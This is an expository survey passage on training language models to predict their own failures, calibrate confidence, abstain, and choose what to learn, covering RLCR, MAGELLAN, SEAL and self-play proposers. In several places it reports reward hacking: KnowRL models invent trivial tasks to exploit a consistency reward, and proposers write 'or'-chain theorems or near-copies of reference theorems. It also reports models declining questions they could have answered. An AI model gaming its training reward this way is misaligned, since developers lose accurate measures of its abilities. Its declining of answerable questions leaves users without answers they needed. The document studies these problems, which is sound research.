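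The spread of a model's predicted probabilities was a better guide to how well it would perform, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. A model that can't distinguish patients who will return to hospital from those who won't tends to give them all similar probabilities. The spread alone accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's results across 31 datasets, and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B.

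Ren and colleagues also found that a model could predict one column of a table very well and do worse than chance on another. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in results. Broad claims such as "good at medical data" are therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular task. This may be one reason the self-ratings failed.

### Repairing the forecasts

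Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated the forecasts with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a record of forecasts and results. For the forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex made after each attempt, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC remained 0.58, because the scaling did not change the order of the forecasts. With so little discrimination, most of the corrected forecasts must lie fairly close to the average success rate of 35%. They are well calibrated but do little to identify the attempts that failed.

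Telling the second agent to look for bugs also lowered the forecasts (the last ones in the table above). For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so the prompt was no more informative than a simple correction. For the other two models, they fell further on failed attempts. In one such case, a reviewer gave a one-line change in a library catalogue an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave it 25%, and the change failed. This improvement in telling failures from successes is promising, but it was not statistically significant, and looking for bugs more than doubled the cost of a review.

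In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to state, after each action, its chance of eventually completing the task. The reward included 1 minus the squared error of this estimate, as in the Brier score, so the agent did best by stating its true chance. In simulated household tasks, the training reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks.

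The gain in discrimination is easy to overestimate. On recordings of earlier attempts, the AUROC for household tasks rose from 0.52 to 0.68, but a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's replies reached 0.79, presumably because long attempts usually fail. Hathidara therefore compared the first few steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task in live runs. The trained agent could recognise from the start which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less able to tell which attempts at a task would succeed. An agent like this could use its forecasts to decide which tasks to decline, but they would be less useful for deciding when to restart an attempt.

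## Training language models to admit ignorance

Platt scaling corrects a model's forecasts but doesn't make the model guess less often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this guessing to how researchers score benchmarks. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

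Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a passable answer with invented details.

### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, then

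expected score of answering = p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
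| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. As t approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, and the best strategy becomes to answer only when certain, as a KWIK learner does.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses figures from the GPT-5 system card to compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 52%. Counting only correct answers puts o4-mini two points ahead. Subtracting a point for each error gives o4-mini a score of −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini a score of −4.

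Kalai and colleagues also want test designers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. The right penalty depends on how the model will be used, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. A model given the penalty can guess when a mistake would do little harm and otherwise decline to answer. They propose adding these penalties to the benchmarks developers already compete on, because separate tests for hallucination attract little attention.

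### Why pretraining produces errors

Marking may explain why models keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the guessing begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They show that a model would learn to guess even if that text contained no false statements.

Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the set. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest don't give the birthday of the person it was about. A new statement from the same source is much like the removed one, so about 20% of new statements will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. This way of estimating what is still unseen comes from Alan Turing. If the model imitates the source, about 20% of the birthdays it states will also be for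 such people. It can only guess those dates, so it will get them wrong about 364 times in 365.

The full result for this kind of fact is

error rate ≥ share of statements seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements. δ measures how badly the model imitates its source, by comparing how much probability the model and the source give to the statements the model considers likely. In the example, the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. With a million training statements instead of 100 million, this lower bound would fall to 0.08 − δ, so the formula is informative only for large training sets.

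A more general version of the result covers other errors. Any language model can be used as a classifier that accepts statements to which the model gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this classifier is tested on an equal mixture of true statements and random errors, the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, less some correction terms. If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier is wrong half the time and the model is nearly always wrong when it states a birthday. Misspellings are rare because spelling has patterns that a model can learn.

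*Innovation* (2026) criticizes how an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines "true". That version defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the source, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement missing from Wikipedia, even a correct one. This criticism is weaker against the 2025 version, which separates valid statements from errors without requiring every valid statement to appear in the source.

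The term δ limits the conclusion more seriously. A program that always replies "I don't know" never makes a false statement, but it imitates its source very badly, so δ is large and the formula allows an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues accept this and conclude that only models fresh from pretraining must hallucinate. Later training can move a model away from imitation and still leave it calibrated, in the sense that it states accurate probabilities for its answers.

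The birthday argument also doesn't explain some familiar errors, such as the references that models often invent. Authors and publishers mention most books and articles many times, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models make this error because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

### Whether models use a stated threshold

Stating a threshold helps only if models act on it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 do so on SimpleQA. All four declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

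Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that 12 versions of four small open models responded much less to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were evidently responding to the option to abstain and ignoring the threshold.

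The models' decisions were also inconsistent. Without the added line, no fixed belief could explain a model's decisions on up to 40% of questions. For example, a model might decline to answer at one threshold but answer at a higher one.

A model might fail here because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right, so Moon ran another test that supplied the probability. If the prompt stated that an answer had a 70% chance of being correct, a model that followed the rule would give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04.

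These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to leading models, though larger models have shown similar faults. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although its instructions set the threshold at only 10%. *I-CALM* (2026), which tries to encourage abstention only through prompts, found that a reward for abstaining had far more effect than the penalty for errors.

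A separate program can apply the threshold instead. Moon recalibrated the models' P(True) values and accepted only answers whose value exceeded the threshold t, which guarantees that raising the threshold never produces more answers. At a threshold of 0.5, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line when Moon calibrated on the test questions themselves. At 0.75, it did worse than the line when Moon calibrated on one collection of trivia and tested on another, so distribution shift remains a problem.

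### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a language model only for correct answers, which encourages guessing for the same reason that ordinary marking does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, and receives

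reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, then

expected reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)²

As with the Brier score itself, the model does best by stating the true probability p that its answer is right, which earns p² on average. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.64, and one that is 40% likely earns 0.16, so the model should still choose the answer more likely to be right.

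Without the correctness term, the reward would be only the squared-error penalty, and a model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously false answer with 0% confidence. Under RLCR that answer earns 0, while an answer with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average. Replacing the squared error with the log loss would again reward deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, even with its confidence stated correctly, so the model would do better to give a false answer with 0% confidence and earn 0.

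Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also averaged its results over six sets of questions it wasn't trained on, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error | AUROC |
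|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR improved both this discrimination and calibration, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. The improvement in discrimination carried over almost fully to other questions, but the improvement in calibration carried over only partly, leaving a large average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy.

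The gain on HotpotQA also looks smaller when measured by the Brier score. RLCR scored 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would score about 0.24.

A second run, on 15,000 mathematics problems, gave weaker results. RLCR cut the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, but a separate confidence model reached an AUROC of 0.78. RLCR matched that figure after brief training on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version was also the best calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy there was 44%, compared with 51% for RLCR without the extra training.

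The models wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward improved calibration much more than this analysis did. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR trains a model to attach a probability to its answer rather than to decline. A user or program can then apply whatever cutoff suits the task. The model doesn't have to compare its confidence with a threshold, which Moon's models could hardly do.

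### Training on agreement and by evolution

RLCR needs correct answers to train on. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to train a model without them. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges eight times whether it can do each one. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority, so six matching judgments out of eight give a reward of 0.75.

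This directly rewards consistency, so a model that called every task feasible would earn the full reward, whatever it could do. Kale and Dhami saw models exploit the reward by inventing tasks that were too simple or too complicated, and they added filters to remove such tasks.

The reported relative gains were up to 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1, a score that combines the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly with the share of cases that should be flagged that the model did flag. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 43.1% on a test of whether the model's verdicts matched its own earlier classification of the tasks, which is again a measure of consistency.

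KnowRL measured F1 on an outside test of 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. Llama's F1 rose from 56.1% to 63.1% after training, but a model that called every question unanswerable would score 66.7%, as F1 is usually calculated. Qwen 2.5 7B scored only slightly more than that after training, at 68.3%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the models calling more questions unanswerable, and KnowRL gives little evidence that they got better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

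Cognizant's *Training Metacognition in Language Models with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a method that uses correct answers. In one conversation the model answers a question, and in another it is asked only whether it knows the answer. The training program makes many copies of the model with small random changes to their weights. It rewards each copy for answering correctly and for correctly predicting whether it would. The next model is an average of the copies, in which copies with higher rewards count more. This avoids calculating a gradient across two separate conversations.

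After training, d′ for telling known from unknown answers was often around 1, and AUROC was about 0.75 for three sizes of Qwen2.5. Saying "I don't know" more often would not alone raise d′, so the method appears to improve discrimination. The company reports that the gain carried over to other datasets and languages.

As with P(IK), a model could earn some of this reward by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues' much larger model had already done better than 0.75 on trivia in 2022, so the result is mainly useful as an improvement for small models.

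### Questions nobody could answer

A model should also decline some questions for reasons other than gaps in its knowledge. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines 20 datasets of such questions. Some have no known answer, while others assume something false, ask for a subjective judgement, depend on outdated facts or omit necessary information, such as a number needed to solve a mathematics problem.

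Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were little better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length reduced their performance at abstaining by an average of 24%, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects of much of that training. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

A likely explanation is that the practice problems in ordinary reinforcement learning nearly always have an answer, and the model gets no reward for pointing out when one doesn't. In a related result, Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training raised their model's calibration error on unfamiliar subjects from 0.40 to 0.46. However, a model that declines fewer unanswerable questions may still recognise them as well as before but be more likely to answer them anyway.

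### Error rates and the cost of refusing

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, gives a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The blog Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on it for three models from the first half of 2026: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and the blog misinterprets them. It calculates that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. That ratio is impossible, because the blog also reports that the model answered 57% of the questions correctly, which leaves at most 43% wrong.

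The 86% must be a share of the questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly. If so, the model was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined 6%, for a score of about 20 per hundred questions. A model can lower its hallucination rate just by declining more, so readers need to consider accuracy too.

Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment shows both sides of the tradeoff. As a simple safeguard, they had the model answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong and declined answers in the table were calculated from the scores they report with and without a one-point penalty.

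| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with the safeguard | Wrong with the safeguard | Declined with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Per hundred questions, the safeguard removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones from GPT-5, and 19 wrong answers and ten right ones from Gemini 3 Pro. It is therefore worth using with GPT-5 if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, and with Gemini if it does more than about half as much. Under ordinary marking, however, the safeguard lowers every model's score, which supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that benchmarks discourage developers from adopting such methods.

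Claude Opus 4.5 already declined a third of the questions without the safeguard. When prompted never to abstain, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it could apparently have correctly answered roughly a quarter of the questions it had declined. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so declining these questions as a group was the better choice. But someone who can check an answer in a few seconds loses little from a wrong guess, and would probably prefer the extra nine correct answers per hundred questions.

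## MAGELLAN and SEAL: systems that choose what to learn next

A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong could study them instead of only declining to answer them. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, and a standard illustration shows how many labels this can save.

Suppose 1,000 positions lie in a row, labelled "yes" past some threshold and "no" before it. A learner that asks about position 500 rules out half of the possible thresholds, whatever the answer. It can then keep asking about the middle of the remaining range, so ten labels are enough. A learner that gets labels for random positions must see both neighbours of the threshold to locate it, which takes 1,500 draws on average if positions can repeat. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general rule that finding a threshold with an error rate of at most ε takes at least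 on the order of 1/ε random labels, but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones.

The learner needs fewer labels only because it knows where it is unsure. It can already work out the label of every position outside the remaining range, so asking for one of those labels would teach it nothing. R-max sends its agent towards "unknown" actions for the same reason.

### When the saving disappears

The search needs more labels when the labels are noisy. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the learner can ask each of its ten questions seven times and take the majority answer. This takes 70 labels and leaves less than a 3% chance that any of the ten majority answers is wrong. But if labels near the threshold are right only 51% of the time, each question there must be repeated thousands of times. According to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), early guarantees for arbitrary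 noise promised at most a constant-factor improvement in the long run.

A wrong assumption does more damage. Suppose the threshold is at 700, but positions 200 to 220 are also "yes". The learner asks about 500, gets the answer "no", and never looks below 500 again. It finishes after about ten labels without discovering its 21 errors, whereas about one in 48 random examples would fall in that range. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) quotes Kääriäinen's earlier conclusion that exponential savings "should not be expected in realistic models of active learning". The paper proposes letting the learner abstain on some inputs to address this.

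The saving also shrinks when the learner must consider a richer set of rules. If the "yes" positions form a block of ten in the row, each "no" eliminates only a few possible blocks, and the learner may need about 100 labels to find the block. If there is only one "yes" position, it may need 999. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows that a helper who points out counterexamples can be exponentially more useful here than one who only answers questions. Once the learner has one "yes" example, about 20 more labels are enough to find both ends of the block. Large neural networks can represent many isolated exceptions, so the threshold example is probably a poor guide to how many labels they can save.

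### Learning progress

An agent that practises skills has to choose which goals to pursue rather than which examples to label. Uncertainty alone is a poor basis for that choice because practice can't reduce some kinds of uncertainty, such as that about a coin flip. Learning progress, the recent change in a learner's success rate on a task, avoids this problem.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Success rate now | Learning progress |
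|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| C | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

Only goal C is worth practising. The agent has almost nothing left to gain on goal A, and it never succeeds on goal B, so it has no successes to learn from there. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under most existing methods of reinforcement learning for language models, a model learns nothing from questions it always fails or always gets right. Many of these methods reinforce the attempts that did better than others at the same question, and no attempt does better if they all earn the same reward.

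Learning progress, however, measures only past improvement. Goal B may become learnable as soon as the agent masters some other skill, so agents usually try a few goals at random as well. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a language model to forecast the effects of practising a task.

Measuring progress also takes many attempts. With ten attempts at goal C before and ten after, the standard error of the difference is about 21 points, as large as the progress itself. A hundred attempts each time would reduce it to about 7 points, but doing this for 25,000 goals would take five million attempts.

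### How MAGELLAN estimates progress

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these attempts by training a language model to predict its own success, including on goals it has never tried. The agent is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters, which learns by reinforcement learning in a text-only world called Little-Zoo.

A goal in Little-Zoo consists of an instruction and a scene. For example, the instruction might be "grow lion" and the scene might contain water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion. The agent has to water the seed, feed the carrot to the cow, and then feed the cow to the lion. This takes at least ten actions, and the agent gets a reward only if it succeeds within 15. The same instruction would be impossible to carry out if the scene had no water.

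Of about 25,000 training goals, 20,000 are impossible. Another 4,000 only require picking something up, 800 require growing a plant, 160 a herbivore and 32 a carnivore. An agent that chose goals at random would spend only about 640 of its 500,000 practice episodes on the carnivore goals.

MAGELLAN chooses goals by repeating these steps:

1. The agent attempts a goal, and the program records whether it succeeded.
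2. An estimator trains on the 5,000 most recent attempts to predict the agent's chance of success from the goal and the scene. It uses the same language model as the agent, with its own small set of adjustable weights.
3. The program saves the estimator's weights after each update and keeps the last 100 versions.
4. For each goal, it calculates

learning progress = |newest version's estimate − oldest version's estimate|

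5. It picks the next goal with a probability proportional to this number. At first it picks every goal at random, and later one in five.

The estimator can apply what it learns from one goal to similar ones. If the agent starts to succeed at growing carrots, its estimated success rate for tomatoes may rise from 30% to 50% before it has tried growing any. The agent then starts practising with tomatoes too. The formula uses only the size of the change, so the agent also practises more on goals it is forgetting.

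Subtracting one estimate from the other also lets the method tolerate some overconfidence. If the estimator always puts the agent's chance of success 20 points too high, it reports 70% and 50% instead of 50% and 30%, and the difference is the same. Overconfident forecasts ruined the contract decisions described earlier. Here, errors can be mistaken for progress only if they change over time or differ between versions of the estimator.

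### What the agent mastered

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals. One picked goals at random. Another tracked progress on each goal using only attempts at that goal. The third tracked progress in five groups that people had sorted the goals into, one for each of the four kinds of task and one for all the impossible goals. The researchers left out regular testing on every goal because it would have taken too much computation.

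MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups of goals to reach 90% success on all four kinds of task. The method with hand-made groups learned faster because, when it chose at random, it chose among groups and could easily avoid the impossible goals, while MAGELLAN chose among single goals, four-fifths of which were impossible. MAGELLAN's self-assessment therefore replaced much, but not all, of what people knew about the tasks.

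They also tested predictions on goals the agent had not practised. The table gives the average error over training, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Each goal separately | Hand-made groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
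| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The method that tracks each goal separately predicts 0% success for any new goal, which was right for carnivores only because its agent never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN overestimated how well its agent would do on new carnivore goals, so it was least accurate on the hardest tasks.

A further test replaced all the training goals with new ones at ten points during training. When the agent was just learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as worth practising and did about as well as the method with hand-made groups. When the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN's estimates gave it no advantage.

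The estimator needed a representation of goals that could change as it learned. When it had to use the language model's original representation, the agent got no further than growing plants. Each run took 80 Nvidia H100 GPU hours, which is a lot for a small model in a simple world. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their results to real-world settings.

### How SEAL writes its own lessons

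MAGELLAN chooses what to practise but doesn't change how it learns. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, which is given a passage or a puzzle and decides how to learn from it. SEAL does this by writing a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes settings for the update, such as the step size. A person can read a self-edit, unlike DiscoRL's learned update rule, which is hidden in a network's weights.

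In the main experiment, the model was Qwen2.5-7B and the material came from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions. Each round of training had four steps:

1. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. The training program updated a separate copy of the model on each self-edit. This was the inner loop.
3. Each updated copy answered questions about the passage without seeing it.
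4. The program kept the self-edit that led to the best answers for each passage, and trained the original model to write more like it. This was the outer loop.

After two rounds, the model was tested on 974 questions about 200 new passages. In one version of the test it learned each passage separately, and in the other it learned all 200 together.

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
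|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so how the model rewrites the material matters. SEAL's 0.7-point lead over the much larger GPT-4.1 is too small to mean much with 974 questions, but its lead is larger with all 200 passages.

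A better prompt raised accuracy as much as training did. The untrained model's self-edits led to 49.3% accuracy with a prompt for a "long list" of statements and 49.4% with a prompt to rewrite the passage in several ways, both above the 47.0% SEAL reached after training. Training still helped with these prompts, raising accuracy with the rewriting prompt to 55.6%. Across five prompts, two rounds of training added between 2.5 and 11.4 points.

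The other experiment used Llama 3.2 1B on puzzles from the first ARC benchmark. Here each self-edit specified how to produce extra examples, for instance by rotating the grids, and how to train on them. Of 40 self-edits for eight new puzzles, 72.5% led to the right answer, compared with 20% before SEAL's training. In-context learning solved none of the puzzles. The model could solve all eight with the best hand-made settings, so the result shows that SEAL can learn to choose good settings, but is weak evidence of its ability on ARC as a whole.

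### Cost, forgetting and the missing self-assessment

SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate one self-edit because it has to train and test a model. A round with 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three repeats needs 750 of these trials, which take about six hours on two H100s. The base model can use the same passages when they are in its input, so self-editing takes a lot of compute to avoid keeping the text there.

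When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update one model on a series of passages, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, though it did not collapse. The reward covers only the current passage, so training does not penalize self-edits that overwrite older knowledge.

SEAL judges a self-edit by its result and never estimates beforehand what the model lacks. This protects it from overconfidence, because a useless self-edit gets no reward however promising it looked. But it also means that SEAL can't choose what to study. The model could already answer nearly a third of the SQuAD questions, yet SEAL spends as much effort on familiar passages as on unfamiliar ones. People also have to supply the passages, questions and correct answers. With an estimator like MAGELLAN's, SEAL could skip familiar passages and return to those the model was forgetting, without a trial update for each decision.

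*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data. However, both that study and SEAL restrict self-edits to training data and settings.

### Models that invent their own exercises

Other systems have a language model invent the tasks it practises. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and a program checks the answers. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes two such systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, that start without any tasks written by people. A common reward for the proposer is

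reward = 1 − s

where s is the solver's success rate on the task. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or always does. A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.75.

This reward uses an estimate of the solver's competence, but it measures only difficulty. In long runs, the proposer can learn to write tasks that are hard for useless reasons. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a system that proves theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. By the end, over 80% of the invented theorems were long chains of statements joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the 3,323 target theorems.

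Their method, SGS, gives the proposer a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and prompts it to write an easier, related one. Another copy of the model scores the result for relevance and clarity, and the program multiplies this score by the difficulty reward. They estimate that with unlimited training SGS would prove 67.1% of the theorems, a 7% higher rate than ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempts, a model with 7 billion parameters had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version did in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had made about 1,900 attempts per target theorem, counting attempts at invented theorems.

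The list of unproved theorems mattered more than the quality score. Removing the score lowered the estimated limit only to 65.5%, but when the proposer also didn't see which theorems were unproved, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A record of failures was therefore enough to direct the practice, without the model having to predict them.

SOAR rewards the proposer for actual learning progress. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Llama 3.2 3B had failed in all 128 attempts. These problems are like goal B above. One copy of the model, the teacher, writes 64 exercises with answers. Another copy, the student, trains on them for ten steps and then tries a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is the student's gain in accuracy.

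The teacher never sees the hard problems, but its exercises quadrupled the student's success rate per attempt on problems from the MATH benchmark and doubled the share that the student solved at least once in 32 attempts. Both rates started very low, though not at zero, since a problem with a 1% success rate has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. The exercises helped even when most of the teacher's answers were wrong, so a model can apparently write useful practice for problems it can't solve.

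Like SEAL, SOAR has to train a model on each set of exercises to judge it. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead estimates an exercise's benefit from gradients. It calculates how learning from the exercise would change the solver's weights, and how the weights would have to change for the solver to do better on a few reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between these two directions. Suppose a model has two weights and the reference problems require a change in the direction (1, 0). An exercise that pushes the weights in the direction (0.6, 0.8) gets a reward of 0.6, and an equally difficult one that pushes them in the direction (0, 1) gets 0.

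In tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model practised programming, and the reference problems were 32 mathematics problems.

| Reward for the proposer | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None (solver training only) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

On mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than giving the proposer no reward. CompassPlay's 2.7-point gain there is uncertain because its results varied by about as much across its three runs. A CompassPlay run took 95 processor-hours, while a reimplemented SOAR took 109 for a shorter run and scored lower.

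The proposer can exploit this reward too. In a version for Lean, it could see its reference theorem, and by the 75th round 96% of its eligible exercises were near-copies of that theorem. Multiplying the reward by the share of new wording reduced the copying. The programming version avoided the problem by hiding the 32 reference problems from the proposer. People chose those problems, as they chose SGS's theorems and SOAR's hard problems, so all three systems invent their own exercises to serve goals that people set.
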